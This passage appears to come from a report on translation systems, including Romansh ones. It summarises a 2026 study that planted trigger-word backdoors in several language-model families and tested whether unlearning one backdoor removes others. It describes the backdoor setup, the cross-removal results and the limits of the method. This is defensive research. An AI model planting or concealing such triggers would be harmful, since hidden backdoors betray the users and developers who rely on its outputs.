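If detection fails, developers may still be able to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three rare words, in models from three families. They then trained copies of each model to ignore one trigger, using text in which the trigger appeared but nothing unusual followed.

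Removing one backdoor sometimes removed others too. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also removed the one that switched it to French, as did removing either of two backdoors that changed the capitalisation. Training on clean text without any trigger had no such effect. In the Gaperon models, removing a backdoor that the researchers had added later also weakened the language-switching triggers from pretraining.

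Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also removes another when the two require similar changes to the model's internal activity. They suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well.

The method did little against two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", unless the researchers targeted them directly. A planted insult or brand name may be more like these than like a change of language. All the triggers also had the same form, so the models may have just learned to ignore three strange words in a row. That wouldn't help against a trigger such as a politician's name, which a translation system can't ignore.

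Each removal used about 84 million tokens of English text, equal to more than half of all the Romansh text that Vamvas and colleagues collected. Because the text was in English, developers of a Romansh system wouldn't necessarily have to use up their own Romansh text. But the experiment covered only English, French and German, and the researchers didn't test whether English text would also remove a backdoor planted in Romansh.
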